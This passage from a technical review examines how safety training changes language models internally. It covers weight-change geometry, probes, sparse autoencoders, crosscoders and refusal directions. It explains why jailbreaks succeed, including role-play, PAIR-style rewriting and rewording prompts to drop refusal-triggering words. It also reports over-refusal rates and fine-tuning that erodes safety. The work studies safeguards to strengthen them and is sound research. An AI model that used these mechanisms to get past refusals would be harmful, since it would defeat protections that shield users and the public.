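| Disguised unsafe $(0.96, 0.28)$ | $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0.56)$ | $(0.96, 0.28, 0.56)$ |

The third output number is always zero under the original matrix $W$, so that direction lies in the left null space of $W$, the set of output directions $W$ cannot produce. The weight change affects only that number, and its effect depends only on the second input number, which is zero for the safe input. The safe output therefore stays the same, while the unsafe output gains a component that the original matrix could not have produced. The term "null space" can mislead here, since nothing about the unsafe input is lost.

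Jain and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this pattern in the trained models. For each $u_i$, they calculated the fraction of its length that lies outside the space of outputs $W$ can produce. This fraction was high for the safety-trained models, but much of that follows from the shape of $W$ alone. $W$ maps 192 dimensions to 768, so at least 576 output dimensions are unreachable, and even a random direction would score about $\sqrt{576/768} = 0.87$ on average. A control model given further training on ordinary instructions is therefore a more informative comparison, and its weight changes scored lower than those from safety training.

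They then checked which inputs trigger the change by computing $\sigma_i\, v_i \cdot a$ at the position where the model predicts its first output token, with every $a$ scaled to length 1. The values were close to zero for safe inputs and clearly larger for unsafe ones, especially after DPO and at the higher learning rate. Some MLP neurons aligned with the first of these vectors and responded mostly to unsafe inputs. From layer to layer, the activations of unsafe inputs also moved steadily further from the space they had occupied before safety training, while those of safe inputs did not.

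This analysis doesn't cover attention, which has to combine information from "design" and "bomb" before an MLP can respond to the pair. Safety training may have changed that step too. If so, unsafe inputs could point more strongly along $v_i$ partly because attention gives the MLP different inputs.

### Why successful jailbreaks land near safe inputs

The artificial language also has versions of the two kinds of jailbreak that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described. For competing objectives, Jain and colleagues paired a safe operator with an unsafe one, or mixed safe and unsafe operands. For mismatched generalization, they used two operators left out of safety training. Each has the same substitution rule as an operator included in that training, much as a translated request has the same meaning as the English one.

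The table shows how accurately the models at the higher learning rate carried out the instructions they should have refused, in percent.

| Safety method | Ordinary unsafe inputs | Mixed operators | Mixed operands | Held-out operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 5.0 | 27.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 |
| DPO | 11.8 | 31.5 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| Supervised | 51.6 | 88.1 | 100 | 100 |

The supervised model scored 51.6% at carrying out ordinary unsafe instructions (the first column) but 99.8% at answering them with null tokens, so the two scores cannot both describe the same freely written answers. The instruction test may have given the model the correct earlier tokens of the forbidden answer and asked it to predict the next one, which would itself be a mild attack. The jailbreak columns may include the same help, so the first column is a better baseline for them than zero.

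According to Jain and colleagues, the attacks succeed because a disguised input has only a small component along the vectors $v_i$, so the weight change $\Delta W$ adds little to it and it stays among the safe inputs. In the invented matrix example, the disguised input receives 0.56 in the third output number instead of 1.6, which leaves it 0.63 from the safe output and 1.22 from the unsafe one. Its score $\tau$ is therefore about 0.59, on the safe side. In the trained models, the separation between safe and attacked inputs shrank as attacks grew stronger. It also shrank gradually as Jain and colleagues appended more artificial vectors, optimized to defeat the model, to an input.

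The analysis covered only successful attacks, which weakens this explanation. Near the end of the network, inputs that the model is about to answer should have similar hidden states, so some of the similarity may result from compliance rather than cause it. Comparing successful and failed attacks that use the same disguise, in layers well before the output, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

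Later studies of full-size models have produced mixed results. *TERM* (2026) plotted activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that jailbreaks overlap with harmless prompts, as Jain and colleagues would predict, but spread over several regions instead of one. This evidence is only qualitative, because the plots compress thousands of dimensions into two. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a similar kind of plot and found that successful jailbreaks lay between the harmful and harmless clusters at layer 5, but entirely within the harmful region by layer 15. If that result holds up, those attacks succeeded even though the model had come to represent the requests as harmful, as one would expect from competing objectives.

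A model's hidden states can also differ clearly between jailbreaks and harmless prompts without representing the jailbreaks as harmful. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that the two become reliably separable in the early layers' hidden states and attention outputs. But the jailbreaks in its data mostly use role-play, personas and explicit orders to ignore safety rules. A classifier could recognize that style even if the model doesn't detect the harmful request.

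### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Safety training also changed how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its input. Jain and colleagues measured this with the local Lipschitz constant, which they computed as the length of the gradient of the most likely next token's score with respect to the input vectors. If the constant is 5, shifting the input by 0.01 changes the score by at most about 0.05.

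After safety training, the constant rose for safe inputs and fell for unsafe ones, most of all with DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues attribute the fall to the training targets, since unsafe inputs all share one answer while the answers to safe inputs depend on every operand. Successful jailbreaks had values closer to those of safe inputs.

They also argue that lower sensitivity makes a model harder to attack, but the attack results only partly support this. Mixed operators succeeded far less often against DPO and unlearning than against supervised fine-tuning, but mixed operands and held-out operators worked at least 96% of the time against all three. This is expected because a gradient describes only tiny changes around one input. A jailbreak that rewrites the request can move it far from that input, to where the model may be as sensitive as it is to safe inputs.

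### Scaling the weight change beyond its trained size

The study's main causal evidence comes from setting the weights to $W + \alpha \Delta W$. Jain and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ up to 1.5, and separation kept growing in every case. But resistance to jailbreaks improved only in the supervised model, not after DPO or unlearning, so greater separation is evidently not enough to make a model more robust.

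Adding the weight change $\Delta W$ from unlearning, a better method, to the supervised model made jailbreaks succeed less often and preserved performance on safe inputs. Moving the weights of Llama 2 7B from the pretrained model towards the chat model and beyond it also increased the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, tested a similar idea on a full-size model. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on 65,600 preference examples. They then took the six strongest output directions of each matrix's weight change, which were enough to reproduce the trained model's safety, and added another 1.25 times that part to the trained weights, so the change along those directions was 2.25 times its trained size. They then fine-tuned the model on other data and counted harmful answers to 100 AdvBench requests, using a GPT model as judge. The table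 shows the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Later fine-tuning data | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 11 | 0 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| Identity Shifting (trains the model to obey absolutely) | 84.3 | 42.3 |
| Pure Bad (harmful answers) | 63 | 9 |

Performance on the new tasks barely changed. The result shows that a larger weight change is harder for later training to undo. It does not extend Jain and colleagues' jailbreak result, because the tests used plain requests.

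It also doesn't show that the strongest directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They took the strongest output directions of the change made by alignment or safety training, then trained the model further on either math problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new update that lay in those directions preserved more of the gain in math than keeping the part in random directions, and it also preserved more of the harmfulness. Removing the same directions from an update trained on both kinds of data reduced math ability and harmfulness together. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behavior in general and that safety has no separate subspace.

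Their result conflicts less with Jain and colleagues' than it appears to, because Ponkshe and colleagues tested the output directions $u_i$, whereas the evidence that $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs concerns the input directions $v_i$. A weight change can act almost only on unsafe requests and still write to directions that matter for many other tasks. But their finding counts against treating the null-space result as proof of a dedicated safety channel. It also suggests a control for *LoX*, which is to scale the strongest directions of an ordinary instruction-training update by the same factor and check whether safety survives just as well.

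*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It reports that the parameters behind harmful answers are easier to separate from those behind useful ones in aligned models than in pretrained models. This would mean that alignment training reorganizes more than the decision to refuse, although the comparison again includes everything else that chat training changes.

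### Separation in full-size models

For their Llama tests, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 safe and unsafe prompts by hand and used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 of each kind. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models formed separate clusters for the two kinds, while the pretrained models did not. Meta had not released a version of Llama 2 with instruction training alone, so the weight change between the pretrained and chat models combines the effects of safety training and all other fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues say in their slides that they verified only some of their claims on Llama.

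The Llama prompts are also a problem. The published safe examples include requests to write a story or teach French, and the unsafe ones include requests to hijack airplanes, steal money or poison the environment. Apart from "design a bomb" and "design a cycle", a model could sort these examples by the verb alone. The artificial language was built around six operators for which this is impossible, but the Llama prompts mostly lack this feature.

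Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, compared base and chat models more carefully. They drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from one data set, PKU-SafeRLHF, and gave both versions of each model identical tokens, including the chat template. They trained a probe (a linear classifier) on the last token's hidden state at four depths. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation.

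| Model | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.915–0.944 | 0.958–0.972 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.907–0.944 | 0.946–0.976 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.931–0.943 | 0.961–0.972 |

The aligned version separated harmful from harmless requests better at every depth, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. A classifier given only the words in each prompt scored 0.834 to 0.846. Most of the information that separates the two kinds of request is therefore already present after pretraining.

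This is consistent with the Llama clusters because a probe and $\tau$ measure different things. In the invented example of distances, a vertical line at 1.25 divides safe from unsafe inputs perfectly even before training, so a probe would score 1 both before and after, even though the separation rises from 1 to 8. A probe can also pick out the one direction that distinguishes the inputs, whereas $\tau$ adds up distances in all directions and can miss a small but consistent difference. The results suggest that chat training mainly enlarges a separation already present in pretrained models. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety data, so how much it contributes to the increase is unknown.

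Lee and colleagues also showed how much the choice of prompts matters. Word counts alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca, the two sets that many studies contrast, with an AUROC of 0.992. A near-perfect probe on those sets is therefore very weak evidence that a model represents harm. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Probes for malicious prompts did poorly on unfamiliar data, and simple counts of short word sequences matched their performance. Experiments with cleaned-up data sets showed that the probes had learned trigger words and the way instructions were phrased.

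The same problem affects a safety metric that builds on Jain and colleagues' clusters. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (Borah, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining two standard clustering indices to judge a model's alignment by how well its activations separate safe from unsafe prompts. When the two clusters are the same size, both indices are multiples of the same ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster variation, so combining them adds little. More seriously, all 5,000 safe prompts come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and the unsafe ones come from collections of hateful or dangerous requests, so a model could score well by separating exam questions from everything else.

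The token position at which researchers measure separation can matter as much as the prompts. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, every version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, the versions whose refusals had weakened kept a median of only 38%. Measurements at the template alone would have suggested that the models had largely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In the artificial language, Jain and colleagues measured weight changes where the model predicts its first output token, which corresponds to the template position in a chat model. Their results may therefore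 reflect the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plotted the final-layer hidden states of three reasoning models on 300 harmless and 300 harmful prompts. The two groups partly overlapped at the last token before the reasoning and separated much more clearly at the last token before the answer. The wider gap may come from what the written reasoning says about the request. The overlap before the reasoning is only weak evidence that the models don't yet distinguish the two groups, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe would find.

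## Finding which directions and features training changed

A wider separation between harmful and harmless requests shows that training moved the hidden states, but it doesn't show which directions they moved in or what those directions represent. Researchers can study both by fitting a map from the old hidden states to the new ones and examining its parts, or by breaking the states into features that a person can name.

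### Fitting a linear map to the change

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, ran the same prompts through a model before and after safety training. For each layer, they found the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predict the new hidden state from the old one:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\text{after}} - (W h_{\text{before}} + b)\rVert^2$$

If training changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero, so $W - I$ describes how the change depends on the old state. A singular value decomposition, which Jain and colleagues also used to analyze weight changes, splits $W - I$ into input directions $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and strengths $\sigma_i$. Pan and colleagues studied the input directions, which they call components.

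They summarized how many components matter with the effective rank, the smallest number $k$ of components that accounts for a chosen share $\eta$ of the total squared strength:

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \eta\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2\big)$$

For example, let $W$ have 4, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with $b = 0$. Training then moves the state $(1,1,1)$ to $(4,2,1)$. The strengths are 3, 1 and 0, and their squares are 9, 1 and 0, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total. The effective rank is 1 for $\eta = 0.8$ and 2 for $\eta = 0.95$. It would be the same if training had moved the states only a hundredth as far, so an effective rank of 1 shows that one direction dominates the change, but not how large the change is. Any shift that is identical for every prompt goes into $b$ and doesn't affect the effective rank.

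Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training, on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The harmful ones included jailbreaks made with several known methods. StrongREJECT uses an AI judge to rate how harmful a model's answers to jailbreaks are, from 0 to 1. The model's average score fell from 0.65 to 0.05 after this fine-tuning.

They trained one version with DPO and another with supervised fine-tuning. In the main text, they describe the supervised version as learning to refuse, but in the appendix they give its training target as a "safe" or "unsafe" label for each prompt. A model that outputs only labels gets a low harm score whether or not it has learned to refuse in conversation.

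In the supervised version, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO version, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO's training pairs lead to more varied outputs. The supervised model's labels could explain the difference just as well, since its last layer only has to determine which of two words to output.

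In the later layers, the strongest component predicted refusal about as accurately as a refusal direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method. Removing layer 25's strongest component from the hidden states left the fine-tuned model unable to refuse.

To interpret the smaller components, Pan and colleagues traced each one's value back through the network and divided it among the words of the prompt. They illustrate the results for layer 14 with one handmade jailbreak:

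| Component of layer 14 | Words that contributed most | Effect on layer 25's strongest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | "divisive", "ideologies" | +0.517 |
| 2nd | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5th | "ChatGPT" | +0.094 |
| 6th | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | +0.086 |

The strongest component responds to the harmful subject, while the others respond to the wording used to disguise the request. Hypothetical framing makes refusal slightly less likely, and a mention of ChatGPT, which is common in role-play jailbreaks, makes it slightly more likely. The sixth component matches a pattern typical of PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. When Pan and colleagues removed this component, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other attacks. This result is much better evidence of what the component does than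 a list of words from one prompt.

A model can keep a useless component and still be at the optimum, because removing that component leaves the loss unchanged. Their proof that every component must serve the training objective therefore fails, since it assumes that a fully trained model would not retain a useless one. Each component needs its own causal test.

If the model learned to refuse particular disguises for harmful prompts, rewording them should get past it. Pan and colleagues used another model to rewrite harmful prompts without the words that contributed most to refusal. Even with 160 examples of each attack in the training data, the rewritten prompts succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 5% for PAIR. But the average harm score of the answers was only 0.03, so few of the successes can have been very harmful. The procedure also kept whichever rewrite worked best, so part of its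 success may come from searching over rewrites rather than from removing those words.

### Describing the change with a sparse autoencoder

Singular vectors must be at right angles to one another, but we have no reason to expect the same of the directions a model uses to represent concepts. A hidden state in Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 entries, but the model may represent far more than 1,152 properties by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap.

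A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to separate these overlapping directions. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and ideally it responds to one recognizable thing, such as apologies or Python code:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

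The vector $z$ lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU keeps every entry that exceeds a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping the number of active features small.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied ready-made autoencoders from Google to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers. Chopra used supervised training to tune separate copies of the model on different tasks. The training data for the safety task was 2,000 harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the raw hidden states before and after training, and the same measure for the autoencoder features, on held-out examples of the same task.

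| Training task | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Math problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

After safety training, the raw similarity at layer 22 was 0.980, but the feature similarity was only 0.707. Chopra concludes that what the hidden states represent changed a lot, even though the states themselves barely changed. The same gap appears after math training, so it is not specific to safety.

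The two similarities are also hard to compare. Suppose training moves a hidden state from $(10, 1)$ to $(10, -1)$. The raw cosine similarity is $99/101 \approx 0.98$. Now suppose the autoencoder subtracts $b = (10, 0)$ and has one feature for positive values of the second entry and another for negative values. The features go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so their similarity is 0. The raw similarity is high only because of the 10, which may be the same for every input and so carry no information. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the raw cosine would make the comparison fairer. Thresholds can also exaggerate small changes, since a feature just above its threshold drops to zero after a slight decrease.

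Chopra then looked at which features most often switched on or off when the original hidden states moved along the main directions of change. A language model sorted these features by their descriptions. For the safety task, only 2 of the 30 listed features at layer 7 were about safety, and none of the 10 at layer 22 were. Most were about reasoning words, formatting, code or unrelated trivia.

Some of this may come from the safety training data, which included no harmless requests. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), training Gemma 3 4B without harmless requests made it refuse so many of them that it was unusable. Chopra does not report how the trained model handled harmless requests, so the feature changes could reflect a general tendency to refuse.

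### Whether the old model's dictionary fits the new model

Chopra kept the autoencoder fixed so that any change in the features had to come from the model. But a fixed autoencoder has only the features it learned from the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds a new direction, part of it ends up in the reconstruction error, and the rest appears as activity in old features that overlap with it. Researchers could then mistake one new direction for a disruption of many unrelated features.

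Of the ten features Chopra lists at layer 22 after safety training, four were unrelated trivia with the smallest dictionary (about 16,000 features), but only one was with the largest (about 262,000). These numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the apparent side effects come from the dictionary. Chopra could check this by testing whether the autoencoder reconstructs the new model's states as well as the old one's, but does not report doing so.

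Fixed probes have a similar weakness. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes training a model against a fixed harmfulness probe. The hidden states moved across the probe's boundary, so the probe failed even though harmful and harmless prompts were still linearly separable. Ordinary safety training doesn't reward a model for evading a probe, but any general shift in its hidden states could have the same effect. Researchers can guard against this by training a second probe or autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and comparing the results.

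### Learning one dictionary for both models

A crosscoder avoids favoring the old model by learning a single dictionary from both. For each token, it computes one set of feature activities $f_j$ from the two models' hidden states, then reconstructs each state with that model's own vectors:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

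A feature whose base vector has almost no length appears to be new in the chat model. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right)$$

This is 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long and 1 if the base vector is zero. If the chat vector has length 4 and the base vector has length 1, it is 0.875, slightly below the 0.9 threshold for a "chat-only" feature.

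Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They found that most of the features the original crosscoder training method marked as chat-only were also present in the base model. The method penalizes the length of the vectors, which can shrink a feature's base vector to zero even when the base model weakly represents the concept. The crosscoder can also reconstruct the same concept in the base model from a different combination of features. BatchTopK, an alternative that drops the length penalty and keeps only the most active features, largely solved the problem.

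They also tested whether the features affect behavior. They added features to the base model's hidden states at layer 13, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. They split the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_j$ into a higher and a lower half. Near the start of an answer, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the lower half closed 6%.

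The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap there. Over full answers it closed only 59%, and the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much. A list of new features can therefore leave out much of what training changed.

Several of the chat-only features relate to refusal but respond to different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and is strongly active on a complaint about French people but inactive on a question about building a bomb. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' finding that several signals contribute to refusal. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on chat template tokens, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction.

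Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that different inputs now activate. Their comparison also covers all of chat training. Applying the method to safety data alone, with a matched control, could be difficult because the two models would be very similar. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that after narrow fine-tuning, ordinary crosscoders use up their limited number of active features on what the models share. To correct this, the paper adds a loss term for the difference between the models' hidden states.

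### Whether safety training changes the early layers

Pan and colleagues conclude that supervised safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions in the first ten of Llama's 32 layers. Chopra concludes that safety training, unlike training on the other tasks, disrupts layer 7 of Gemma's 26 layers more than layer 22. These conclusions conflict because both concern roughly the first third of the network, but the measurements behind them conflict much less.

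Pan and colleagues rely on an effective rank of 1, which is compatible with a large change in one direction. Chopra relies on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7, compared with 10 at layer 22. Chopra got these counts by flagging directions of change that switched unusually many features on or off, then listing the top ten features for each direction. The counts therefore show that layer 7 had three flagged directions and layer 22 had one, not how many features training disrupted in total.

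Chopra's other measurements suggest the opposite. Feature similarity after safety training was higher at layer 7 than at layer 22 (0.898 against 0.707), and the layer 7 value was almost the same as after math training. A single direction accounted for 89% of the variation in the change at layer 7, but only 20% at layer 22. Pan and colleagues also found a change concentrated in one direction at an early layer. This concentration isn't unique to safety training, since a single direction accounted for 68% of the variation at layer 7 after math training.

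The training and measurements differed too. Pan and colleagues trained on harmful and harmless prompts and measured hidden states at the first generated token. Chopra trained only on harmful requests and measured them at every token. If Chopra's training taught the model to refuse everything, it could have shifted all the model's hidden states in the same way. Pan and colleagues' method would have included such a shift in $b$ and left it out of the analysis.

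On this evidence, safety training changes early layers, mostly in one direction, and there is little reason to think it changes them more than other training does. Researchers could test whether the early change matters for refusal by restoring the first ten layers to their weights from before safety training and checking whether the model still refuses.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

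A difference between average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts could represent the harm in the request, the decision to refuse it, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining harmful requests that a chat model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden states in these cases with the average hidden states for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was still close to other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the two directions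 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues devised another test in which the two should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

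This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusal, because here it produced a word of agreement. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm, because "No" is the correct answer for the cake but could also begin a refusal. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post summarizing the work, questioned whether such a "No" should count as a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction mostly promotes refusal words rather than a considered decision to decline.

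In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, the user wants to make a bomb, and adding the refusal direction changes the model's answer from the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to favor the word "No" whatever the request, which would hide any effect on the judgment of harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

The distinction complicates Jain and colleagues' account of jailbreaks, in which a disguised request succeeds because its activations resemble those of safe requests. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 was correct on 75% of persuasion jailbreaks that had worked on the model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. For these prompts, better safety training might need to strengthen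 the link between the two signals more than the recognition of harm. That recognition also changes little when later training makes a model accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes fine-tuning that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports improved safety with no loss of general ability.

The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm, while refusal directions are more consistent. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace also found related but distinct directions for seven categories, with privacy the furthest from the rest. All seven directions changed sharply between the base model and the supervised version, then little through DPO and the final stage. Because they changed almost in unison, the change may come from a general reorganization of the model rather than anything it learned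 about harm.

### How the training method affects the refusal mechanism

In Olmo, DPO came after supervised fine-tuning and may have had little left to change. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained their plain, reasoning and ORPO versions separately from the same base models. Besides comparing refusal directions, they used activation patching to find which parts of each model produce refusals. They replaced an internal value from a run on a harmful prompt with the matching value from a harmless one, then computed

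$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the model's score for a refusal token minus its score for a compliance token. An effect of 1 means that the replacement makes the model behave as it does on the harmless prompt. A positive effect means that the part promotes refusal, and a negative one that it suppresses it.

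Which parts of a model are most influential appears to depend on the base model as well as the training method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most influential part after plain fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After training with reasoning, it was an MLP in layer 31 that promoted refusal (+0.90), and after ORPO the effects were spread over several MLPs. In Gemma 2 9B, all the parts measured had similar effects after plain fine-tuning and ORPO, from 0.24 to 0.47. After training with reasoning, a few MLPs were influential and the attention heads had very weak effects. In Qwen3 8B, MLPs were the most influential parts regardless of training method.

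The three methods also differed in safety. The table shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts that led to an answer Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as harmful, and the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
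| | Reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Models trained with ORPO usually resisted jailbreaks best, but ORPO used its own set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety data, so safety examples probably made up a larger share of its training data. The comparison between plain and reasoning training is less confounded. Reasoning training reduced over-refusal in all three models. It also reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT in all three, though by much less in Qwen, but made little difference on WildJailbreak.

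Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these internal mechanisms explain which attacks succeed. They think plain fine-tuning is weak against role-play and similar attacks in Llama and Gemma because it relies on attention heads, which they consider sensitive to wording. Their Gemma results do not fit this explanation well. Plain fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal evenly over the parts of that model, yet the harmfulness rate on StrongREJECT was 31% with plain fine-tuning and zero with ORPO.

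The details of the mechanisms are also uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts for Gemma, the ranking of influential parts was stable for the reasoning version (a correlation of 0.93) but not for plain fine-tuning (0.45) or ORPO (0.39). They also trained each model only once per method, so some differences may come from the random seed. The broader finding that reasoning produces a distinct refusal direction is better supported, because it held in all three models.

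In the Gemma reasoning model, adding the refusal direction in layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless states differed most relative to their size, cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it in the later layers where patching had the largest effects cut the rate by only 5.8 points. In Llama, the same kind of intervention damaged the model. At a strength of 10, the plain version's accuracy on a set of exam questions fell from 35.5% to zero, so a drop in harmful answers at that strength would be weak evidence of refusal.

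Some training objectives produce safer answers without explicit refusals. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* also describes training against probes that researchers kept updating as the model changed. This training substantially reduced harmful answers from a model whose refusals researchers had previously removed. The model tended to reinterpret harmful requests as innocent ones or change the subject. Counting stock refusal phrases would miss this behavior, and a refusal direction computed from explicit refusals might miss it too.

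## Measuring which tokens the model attends to when it refuses

A chat template contains the same tokens for every request, so the hidden state at its last token reflects the request only because attention heads have moved information there. Measuring attention can help show where that information came from, but not whether the model used it, so researchers also disable or alter heads and check whether the model still refuses.

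### Summing attention over a region

To measure attention, researchers first choose a target token, which receives the information, and a group of source tokens that might supply it. For refusal, the usual target is the last template token, where the model produces the first token of its reply. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, divided the source tokens into two regions, the user's instruction and the template tokens that follow it. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they summed the attention weights from the last token $T$ to each region $R$ and averaged over $N$ prompts:

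$$\alpha_R(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i \in R} A^{(\ell,h)}_{T,i}(x_n)$$

They did this separately for harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference:

$$\delta_R(\ell,h) = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}(\ell,h) - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}(\ell,h)$$

For example, suppose a head gives the instruction a total weight of 0.50 on harmless prompts and 0.30 on harmful ones, and gives the template 0.20 on harmless prompts and 0.45 on harmful ones. Then $\delta$ is −0.20 for the instruction and +0.25 for the template. The remaining weight, 0.30 on harmless prompts and 0.25 on harmful ones, goes to the tokens before the instruction.

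The sum of attention weights over a region depends on how many tokens the region has. A head that attends equally to 20 instruction tokens and 5 template tokens gives the instruction a total weight of 0.8 without favoring it. Leong and colleagues therefore paired each harmful request from the JailbreakBench data set with a harmless Alpaca instruction of the same length in tokens. The two sets still differ in topic and phrasing, so some of the difference in attention may be unrelated to harm.

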